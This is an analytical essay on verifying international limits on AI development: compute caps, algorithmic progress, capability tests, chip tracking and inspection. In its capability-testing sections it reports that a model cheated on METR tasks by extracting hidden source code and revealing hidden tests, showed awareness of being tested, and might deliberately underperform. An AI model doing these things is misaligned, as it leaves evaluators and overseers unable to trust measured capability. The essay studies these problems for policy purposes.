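In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that states track each other's chips and account for the hours those chips run. They list progress in algorithms among the core difficulties. Even an inspector who counts every chip correctly does not know how much AI capability a rival can get from them.

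### Measuring progress as a remainder

Algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve the same AI capability with less computing. Nobody can observe it directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares measuring it to measuring productivity, which economists calculate as the growth that remains after they account for extra labour and capital. AI researchers similarly measure how much capability rose, subtract the part explained by extra computing, and credit the rest to better methods. The remainder also includes gains from better training data, so some researchers prefer to call it software progress.

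The simplest approach is to compare how much computing models from different years need to reach the same score. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching the best image classifier of 2012 took 44 times less computing by 2019, or about 1.7 times less each year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the score chosen. With an easy score, new methods seem to save little, because early models could have reached it with slightly more computing. Early models might have needed an enormous amount to reach a hard score, so new methods then seem to explain almost all the progress.

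Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's size, training data and error in predicting a standard set of texts. Rather than choose a single score, they fitted a formula in which error falls as models and datasets grow, and each year of progress has the same effect as a fixed percentage increase in both. The computing needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is close to a threefold gain each year, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training.

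The formula assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most computing also had the best methods, the formula cannot properly separate the effect of computing from the effect of methods. Anson Ho returned to this problem in 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He wrote that correcting for it might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, and called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

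Other estimates also cluster near threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more, a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a threefold figure from the falling price of using models. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because neither estimate measures what Ho and his colleagues measured.

### Joining the benchmarks together

Researchers usually compare newer models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A benchmark often becomes too easy within a year or two, so it cannot show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, they could place all of them on one scale of capability, *C*. They related capability to training computing, *F*,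 by

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *k* is how much extra computing helps and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share methods and data and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

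This figure depends heavily on the 12 Llama models. The first two families imply progress of about fivefold and fourfold a year, but the third implies twentyfold, because computing seemed to help it less and more of its improvement was therefore attributed to better methods. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 to 50. Tracking the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives about ninefold.

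### Reaching an old capability more cheaply

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, addresses the narrower question of how quickly the computing needed to match a capability falls once one developer has reached it. The team scored models from 2023 to 2025 by their average on ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, it drew a line through the models that had reached that score with the least training computing so far. The computing required fell sixteenfold a year on the median line, and almost sixtyfold on an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores.

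Matching an existing model is easier than building the first one. Followers know the goal is possible, may know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on text that the leader's model generated. The leader has none of these advantages, so a sixteenfold rate of catching up does not mean that the best models improve as if their computing had grown sixteenfold.

The method is also fragile. On one trend line, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability fell about 30,000-fold a year. The line began with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a similar level with far less estimated computing. The drop reflected a difference between the two companies, not a week's progress. In the full post, MIRI removed Grok 3, and the line still fell more than 3,000-fold a year, which is hardly more believable. Removing Grok 3 and another suspect model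 from the whole analysis lowered the weighted average from about 60-fold to 44-fold a year but left the median at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure. Even the median is probably somewhat high, because newer developers may tune their models to the benchmarks, and many newer models do extra computing when they answer. MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

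### Gains that appear only in large runs

Some methods help large models much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of these innovations saved less than half the computing. The exception was the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The older LSTM design needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level that took larger runs.

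Gundlach and his colleagues extended these trends to the largest runs of 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year, but less than 100-fold for small runs. Nearly all of the gain came from switching to transformers and from balancing model size against the amount of training text. They extrapolated very far, since their LSTM runs were about 100,000 times smaller than the largest runs of 2023, but their direct comparisons show the gap between LSTMs and transformers widening with scale.

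If this is right, earlier studies counted some growth in computing as progress in methods. A developer that adopted the transformer once and then only built larger models would seem to improve its methods every year when its models were compared with LSTMs. A cap on computing would stop that part of the progress.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested smaller training runs directly. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, combining publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Together, the newer recipes and data improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Measured separately, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han think the recipes mattered mainly because they made much larger runs workable.

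Their figure is probably too low for the models that governments would want to limit. It leaves out gains that need scale, gains from text written by other models, and gains from post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. In 2026, Ho guessed that the figure with post-training included was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, but takes this range from a 2024 study.

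### A cap of 10^24 FLOP

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and training methods become *r* times as efficient each year. After *t* years, a run at the cap gives the capability that required 10^24 × *r*^*t* FLOP when the ban began. The table below shows the result after two years, and how far governments would have to lower the cap to cancel the gain.

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Run at the cap after two years equals an earlier run of | Cap that would cancel the gain |
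|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Patel and Han | 2.5×10^24 | 4.1×10^23 |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.4×10^24 | 2.3×10^23 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 9×10^24 | 1.1×10^23 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.6×10^25 | 2.8×10^22 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2.6×10^26 | 3.9×10^21 |

With a threefold rate of improvement, a permitted run would come close to the capability that the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP originally marked. With a sixfold rate, it would pass that level in about 15 months. Because the chips would be the same, an inspector who counted them would report full compliance.

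Which row applies depends on which models already exist when the cap begins. If developers have already trained much more capable models with larger runs, others can learn from those models, and a rate near MIRI's may apply for a while. Once permitted models match the best existing ones, developers have no better models to learn from, and progress should slow to the rate at which new capabilities appear.

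### Lowering the cap

Governments could lower the computing cap each year to hold capability constant, but they would need to know how fast the computing required for a given capability falls. If they assume it falls by a factor of *s* each year and the true factor is *r*, then after *t* years the effective computing of a permitted run is (*r*/*s*)^*t* times the intended amount. With an assumed factor of 3 and a true factor of 6, it is four times the intended amount after two years and 16 times after four. If the true factor is 16, it is about 28 times the intended amount after two years.

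Overestimating the rate of progress also causes problems. If governments assume that efficiency improves by a factor of 16 a year and the true factor is 3, after two years they will ban models 28 times smaller, measured in computing at the original efficiency, than the ones they set out to stop. Many harmless models would become illegal, and a state that thought the rule pointless would have less reason to obey it.

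A lower cap is also harder to monitor. If one chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^24 FLOP occupies about 960 chips for a month. If the cap falls to 1.1×10^23, a forbidden run needs only about 110 chips for a month, and at 3.9×10^21 it needs four. Inspectors may be able to find a thousand chips hidden in one building, but they will not find every hidden group of four. The faster methods improve, the sooner a falling cap reaches a level that nobody can verify.

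Governments might instead measure progress as it happens and adjust the cap to match. In 2025, Ho and his colleagues tested whether their combined benchmark scale could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected the doubling within two or three months, but it also indicated an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that contained none. Ho and his colleagues recommend using it only as a prompt for further investigation. A treaty that automatically lowered its cap after each signal would often lower it by mistake.

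### Ways around a training cap

Epoch AI argues that regularly updating the threshold is probably not enough, because developers now gain capability in ways that a count of training operations leaves out or understates. Updates might be enough if better pre-training methods were the only problem.

Developers can improve a model's performance by using more computing when it answers. Reasoning models receive extra training that teaches them to work through a problem at length before they reply. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a benchmark of hard science questions and 50 percent on difficult mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 percent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computing used in GPT-4o's pre-training, so it would add little to the total counted under a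 cap on training. The computing used for the answers would not count at all. Tools such as web search and programs for running code can raise performance further without more training.

Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the computing. If a run at the cap could do as well, 10^24 FLOP would nearly reproduce a model that had taken about 3×10^25. That ratio comes from one small model and may not hold for large ones. Distillation is still a loophole, because regulators typically count only the student's training. They could count the teacher's too, but someone may have trained the teacher legally before the cap began, or it may belong to another country.

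### Secret methods and missing experiments

These studies rely mostly on models for which developers or outside analysts have published enough to estimate the computing used. Many leading companies do not disclose how much computing they used. MIRI left out o1, for example, because it had no good estimate of the model's computing. A government laboratory working in secret would not appear in the data. Its methods could be better or worse than the published ones, and a large sample of open models cannot show which. Even a joint measurement like the one at Shagan River would help only briefly, because a laboratory can change its methods afterwards.

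The studies also cover years when developers were free to build ever larger models. The computing used for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. No one has yet observed how quickly methods improve when large runs are illegal.

Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on computing might slow progress considerably. Developers would lose the gains that only large training runs deliver, and they would find it harder to discover new ones, since a method that looks ordinary in a small trial may be excellent at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the first point with an extreme case, in which capability equals training computing multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training computing. With 10 units of computing, raising quality from 4 to 10 lifts capability from 40 to 100. Raising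 it from 10 to 100 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips, so in this case a fixed cap on computing would eventually stop capability from growing.

The evidence on data suggests the real world is less favourable. Developers can test a new way of filtering text on small models, and in Patel and Han's experiment better data gave most of the gain without any large runs. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before he wrote, although training computing had grown little. A ban on large runs would probably slow algorithmic progress, but it would also give every developer a strong reason to search for methods that work below the cap and not to publish any they found.

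## Tests of what an AI model can do

A cap on training computing allows more capable models as methods improve. Governments could avoid this problem by limiting capability itself, with inspectors testing models instead of counting chips. For example, an agreement might forbid any model that scores above 80 percent on a test of planning, however much computing its developer used.

A test may understate what a model can do, because the result depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring out the model's abilities. A model that fails a task with one set of tools may succeed with another, so a score is a lower bound on capability. If the limit is 80 percent, a score of 85 percent shows a violation, but a model that scores 60 percent may be within the limit or may have been tested badly.

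Missile tests gave foreign governments firmer evidence than AI tests do, because the missile's owner needed the test flights and those governments could track them by radar. An AI developer can test its best setup inside its own data centre, where no outsider sees the result, and give inspectors a weaker one.

### One model, two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. The foundation first tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline.

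To play, a model needs a harness, software that shows it the state of the game and carries out its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for a new OpenAI model with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it grows long.

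| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best result with the Provider Adapter was better than the best with the Standard harness and cost less, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000. Astra would have stayed within an 80 percent limit at every setting with the Standard harness and exceeded it at every setting with the Provider Adapter.

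ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, which lets models from different companies compete under the same minimal conditions. But a government verifying a limit needs to know what the owner could do with the model, and the owner will use the best software available. Mixing up results from the two kinds of test can mislead even specialists. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared Astra's 99.9 percent, achieved with a different harness, with the 7.8 percent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent.

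Sol's low score had surprised its developer. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

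Inspectors cannot correct every Standard score by multiplying it by the same factor. On the public games, a better harness raised Sol's score 2.9-fold. It raised Astra's 5.6-fold at low effort but only 1.6-fold at maximum effort, partly because a score cannot go above 100 percent. The right correction for a harness depends on the model and its settings, unlike the seismologists' correction for Shagan River.

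A model that scores 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and a much stronger one would get almost the same result, so parties to an agreement based on the test could no longer use it to tell the two apart. ARC Prize also stresses that the games are narrow and have fixed rules, and does not claim that Astra can learn any skill a human can.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long people take to do each task and uses that as the task's length. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50 percent success rate. It is not how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

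In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

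| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If the testers count cheating as failure, its success rate is 30 percent and its horizon is less than 20 hours. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is more than 20 hours. If they discard the four attempts, it has solved three of six, and the horizon is exactly 20 hours. Sol's cheating had a large effect because METR had few long tasks, and discarding the attempts left several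 of the most informative tasks with no data.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for measuring honest work, but it may understate the ability of a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly, while counting cheating as success may overstate it. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

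The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double about every four months, roughly their recent pace, the scoring rule alone changed the result by as much as about a year and a half of progress would. If an agreement had banned models with a horizon above 24 hours, the United States and a rival could have looked at the same attempts by Sol and disagreed about whether the model was legal. The negotiators would have to specify in the agreement how to score cheating, much as SALT II's negotiators decided how to count a missile that practised releasing a warhead without dropping one.

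### When a model recognises a test

METR also saw what it called "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. METR could see this partly because OpenAI gave it access to the model's unedited reasoning. Unlike the rock under a nuclear test site, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It may also underperform on purpose, or its owner may make it underperform.

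Signs that Sol recognised it was being tested do not prove that it performed worse than it could. METR found it mildly reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since such a model could have learned to avoid detection. A low score would be similarly ambiguous for inspectors, because it could come from a weak model or from a strong one that was deliberately underperforming.

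### Scores and real work

A high score can also overstate what a model can do in practice. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks whose results a computer can check. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, which indicate that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest. A score is still a lower bound on what the model can do in the test, but the test may measure something other than the capability that governments want to limit.

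METR has tried to close this gap. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

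Open-ended tasks are closer to real work, but they are less suitable for an agreement between rivals. A computer can check whether a program runs, but METR's staff had to judge whether a design was useful, and judges from two hostile governments might not agree. Negotiators would have to choose between tests that both sides would score the same way and tests that come closer to the abilities they fear.

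### How far behind is the other side?

Inspectors can test only the models they have access to. To assess a rival's AI programme, analysts often start with its released models and estimate how many months the programme is behind the leader.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Most of the leading open-weight models came from Chinese companies and the leading closed ones from American companies. The lag is therefore a guide to the gap between the two countries' released models, but only a rough one, because Chinese companies also keep some models closed.

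Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule is lenient, since an open-weight model counts as having caught up even if it does better in only 5 percent of the resampled data. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have a higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months.

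In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined only cyber skills and estimated that leading open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four to seven months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on these tasks as the best closed models of February. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as a closed model released in November 2025. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

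The two studies found opposite trends. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap rose slightly from three months, while AISI's fell from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Both could be right, because Epoch AI measured general capability and AISI measured only cyber skills. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. It also made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance, so it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

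Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. Leading companies also do not always release their most capable models, and Epoch AI can include only models with enough public scores.

Because some models are unreleased, the true gap between the leader and the follower could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released models. Suppose both sides improve steadily, and the leader keeps each model private for *x* months before release and the follower for *y* months. If their released models are four months apart, their private ones are 4 + *x* − *y* months apart. The true gap is eight months if the leader waits five months and the follower one, and zero if those delays are reversed. Gan's model of an AI pause depends on the size of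 the true gap, but analysts who see only released models don't know *x* or *y*.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

OpenAI has provided unusually clear evidence that private models can be ahead of public ones. On 1 August 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, about a month before OpenAI released Astra. The company then announced more mathematical results from a model it had not released.

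On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid service. OpenAI had expanded this kind of testing because its mathematics benchmarks had become too easy, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The company gave no release date for the model.

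Outsiders can check part of this evidence without access to the model. Many of the proofs are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the other proofs could contain errors. It is harder to check how the company obtained the results. It said that nearly all of them came from one AI agent answering one prompt, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said people should treat claims about single agents as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

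The manuscripts therefore set a lower bound on what OpenAI could do with its model, staff and computers together, but they do not establish what the model could do alone. The combined capability may matter more for estimating a rival's strength. Outsiders know about it only because OpenAI wanted mathematicians to see the results. A military laboratory with an equally capable model would have good reasons not to publish its results.

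### Testing with fuller access

The best reply to these objections is that repeated tests by several parties, with full access, would narrow the uncertainty. ARC-AGI-3 supports this. ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier OpenAI model's failures prompted OpenAI to examine some of Sol's attempts, and OpenAI found the fault in the harness. A tester working alone might have kept believing the lower score. ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness.

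Since each honest score is a lower bound, inspectors should use the highest one, not the average. If each team independently had a 40 percent chance of finding an arrangement that brings out a model's full capability, three teams would all miss it about 22 percent of the time, and five about 8 percent. But if every team uses the same generic harness, they will all make the same error, just as extra seismic stations could not correct an analyst's mistake about geology.

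Access to unreleased models also helps. METR spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that, on the company's own index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. An earlier estimate, which left out the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. The difference is small given the estimate's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could explain them by a single jump with no lasting acceleration, and that the internal models rule this out.

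The public could not check much of METR's work at Anthropic. The company had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details might help other developers advance faster. OpenAI similarly had to approve the text of METR's evaluation of Sol, although METR said this had not changed its conclusions. Both companies had invited METR, which is from their own country. A government would have much stronger reasons to keep a rival's inspectors away from its best model.

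Even with full access to a model, inspectors would not know when to stop testing, because there is no accepted standard for how much elicitation is enough. The owner can also improve the surrounding software the day after the inspectors leave. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. The contrast is not complete, since other teams can rerun a benchmark.

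The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a way to reduce the trade-off between transparency and security. Two parties would agree on testing software that both could read. One would supply a secret model and the other a secret set of questions, and the chips running the test would reveal only the final results. The board doubts that current chips could protect these secrets against every state. Inspectors would also lose much of the information that made METR's evaluation of Sol useful. METR could study the model's attempts and reasoning, which allowed it to see that some successes came from cheating. Inspectors who received only a final score would have to rely on the agreed software to detect cheating, including methods nobody had seen when the two sides approved the software.

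## Proposals for verifying limits on AI

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI begin with chips, because inspectors can count them. Inspectors cannot tell from a count what the chips are doing, which model they trained or whether someone has found a better training method. The more comprehensive proposals try to monitor those things too, though research into better methods is the hardest to observe.

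No government has accepted such an agreement, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every kind of thinking, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

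| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Training a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

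The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and his colleagues calculate that 16 would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. Someone who owned fewer chips than the limit could therefore train a small model freely but would find a banned run impractical. The ban would apply only to new training runs, so people could keep using larger models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train.

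They call these numbers best guesses, and other proposals differ widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one plan that would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for an international laboratory and ban those above 2.5×10^25. Another plan would reserve models above 10^24 for a multinational consortium.

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to track chips without new technology. Each state declares its data centres and lists the chips in them. Inspectors visit, choose chips at random from the list and check that they are there. Cameras monitor the chips between visits, and owners report every sale or move. The draft agreement would require 14 days' notice of a move and an updated list every 90 days. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry in less than a year. It would show how much computing power a country has and where, but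 not what the chips compute.

Random checks work well for declared chips. If 1 percent of the chips on a list were missing, inspectors who checked 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of noticing. But they can't detect chips that the owner never listed this way, and millions of AI chips were already in use before anyone tried to track them. Scher and his colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Enforcing their proposed limit of 16 would therefore depend on sales records, interviews and informants.

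New chips are easier to track. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. The draft's commentary cites the INF Treaty's monitoring of missile factories as a precedent. That monitoring could not detect missiles from undeclared factories, but a secret factory for advanced chips would be harder to equip because only ASML makes the machines it would need.

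Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer timed signals from servers in known places and sign each answer with a secret key stored on the chip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would reveal only a rough position and might make some visits unnecessary. The method depends on keeping the key safe from the chip's owner. Scher and Thiergart expected a secure version to take at least two years.

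### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and Thiergart propose that the chips' owner log every job and that inspectors check the log by repeating some of the work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains how inspectors could do these checks without seeing the owner's secrets.

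As the chips work, the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each job, a short string of characters that identifies the code and data without revealing them and no longer matches if anyone alters them. The other state later chooses some jobs to inspect. The owner sends the original code and data for those jobs to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard together. Computers there check whether the files match the commitments, repeat part of the work and compare the results with the log, and only the verdict leaves the building.

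The owner must also show that the logged jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time, because even a small unexplained share of a large data centre's computing could be enough for a forbidden training run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, and its logs account for 99 percent of their time. The remaining 1 percent is equivalent to 100 chips working all year, or about 1.3×10^24 FLOP, which is more than the draft allows in one training run. This assumes that the owner could use all the unexplained time for one project, which might be difficult.

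A simpler method limits the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange adjustments to its parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of adjustments is 140 gigabytes, while a page of text is only a few kilobytes. A slow connection can therefore carry a model's answers to its users but would make large-scale training very inefficient. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and slow links to everything else. Inspectors could check the equipment without reading any code, and the method needs only minor changes to existing technology. It would become less useful if developers learned to train well over slow connections, so the draft agreement also restricts research on such training.

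Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine hardware with older methods. They describe six "layers" and argue that each, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself:

- security features inside the AI chips
- network taps, which intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
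- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A network tap could reveal a great deal, so both sides would have to examine the device and limit what it reports. Baker and his colleagues expect that owners could get around the hardware layers until engineers solve many problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

### Checking which model was tested

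An agreement might require inspectors to test models as well as chips. The test would be of little use if the owner submitted a weaker model than the one it used. To guard against this, the owner's chips could calculate a digital fingerprint of the model when training ends. Changing even one parameter would change the fingerprint. The chips would calculate it again before the test, and so would the machines that serve the model to users. Matching fingerprints would show that the inspectors had tested the same model that users receive. The test would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that keeps each side's data from the other.

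The basic technology exists. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined showed how organisations could inspect code together and run it on their private data without revealing the data to each other. Harack believes companies could already use this approach on a large scale. But the participants in the demonstration were cooperating, and he gives no figures on how well the protection would resist an attack. Like the UN Scientific Advisory Board, he doubts that current chips could protect secrets from the most capable states.

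A fingerprint identifies the model but not the software around it. The draft agreement's definition of methods used to create advanced models excludes those that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Under that definition, the better harness that raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score would be permitted. But according to the draft's commentary, the limits on research should cover better ways of running models as well as better ways of training them. Negotiators would have to settle whether the definition or the commentary applies.

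Inspectors would also have to overcome weaknesses in the tests. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report notes that AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them in 2026, but suggests that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed AI development.

### How soon inspectors could start

The three main reports on verification are all fairly optimistic, but they make different assumptions.

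| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity to monitor | Large training runs, including runs spread over smaller sites | Thousands of AI chips working for months | AI work in large and small data centres |
| Available first | Physical inspections, whistleblowers and interviews | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Checks involving staff, and security features in some current chips |
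| Main need | Secure hardware and data centres that both sides trust | Secure chips, network taps and sensors | Monitoring hardware and a neutral data centre |
| Conclusion | Many agreements are probably verifiable, given strong political will | States could eventually be confident, if research succeeds | Not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort |

Harack and colleagues reached the last conclusion in the table, on rules for data centres, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites, that methods would improve quickly, and that an agreement would have to cover secret military work. They expect monitoring devices outside the AI chips to arrive soonest, perhaps after several months of focused work, because engineers can build them from older, simpler components that both sides can examine.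 New features inside AI chips would take several years to spread, and neither side could easily confirm that a finished chip contained no hidden functions.

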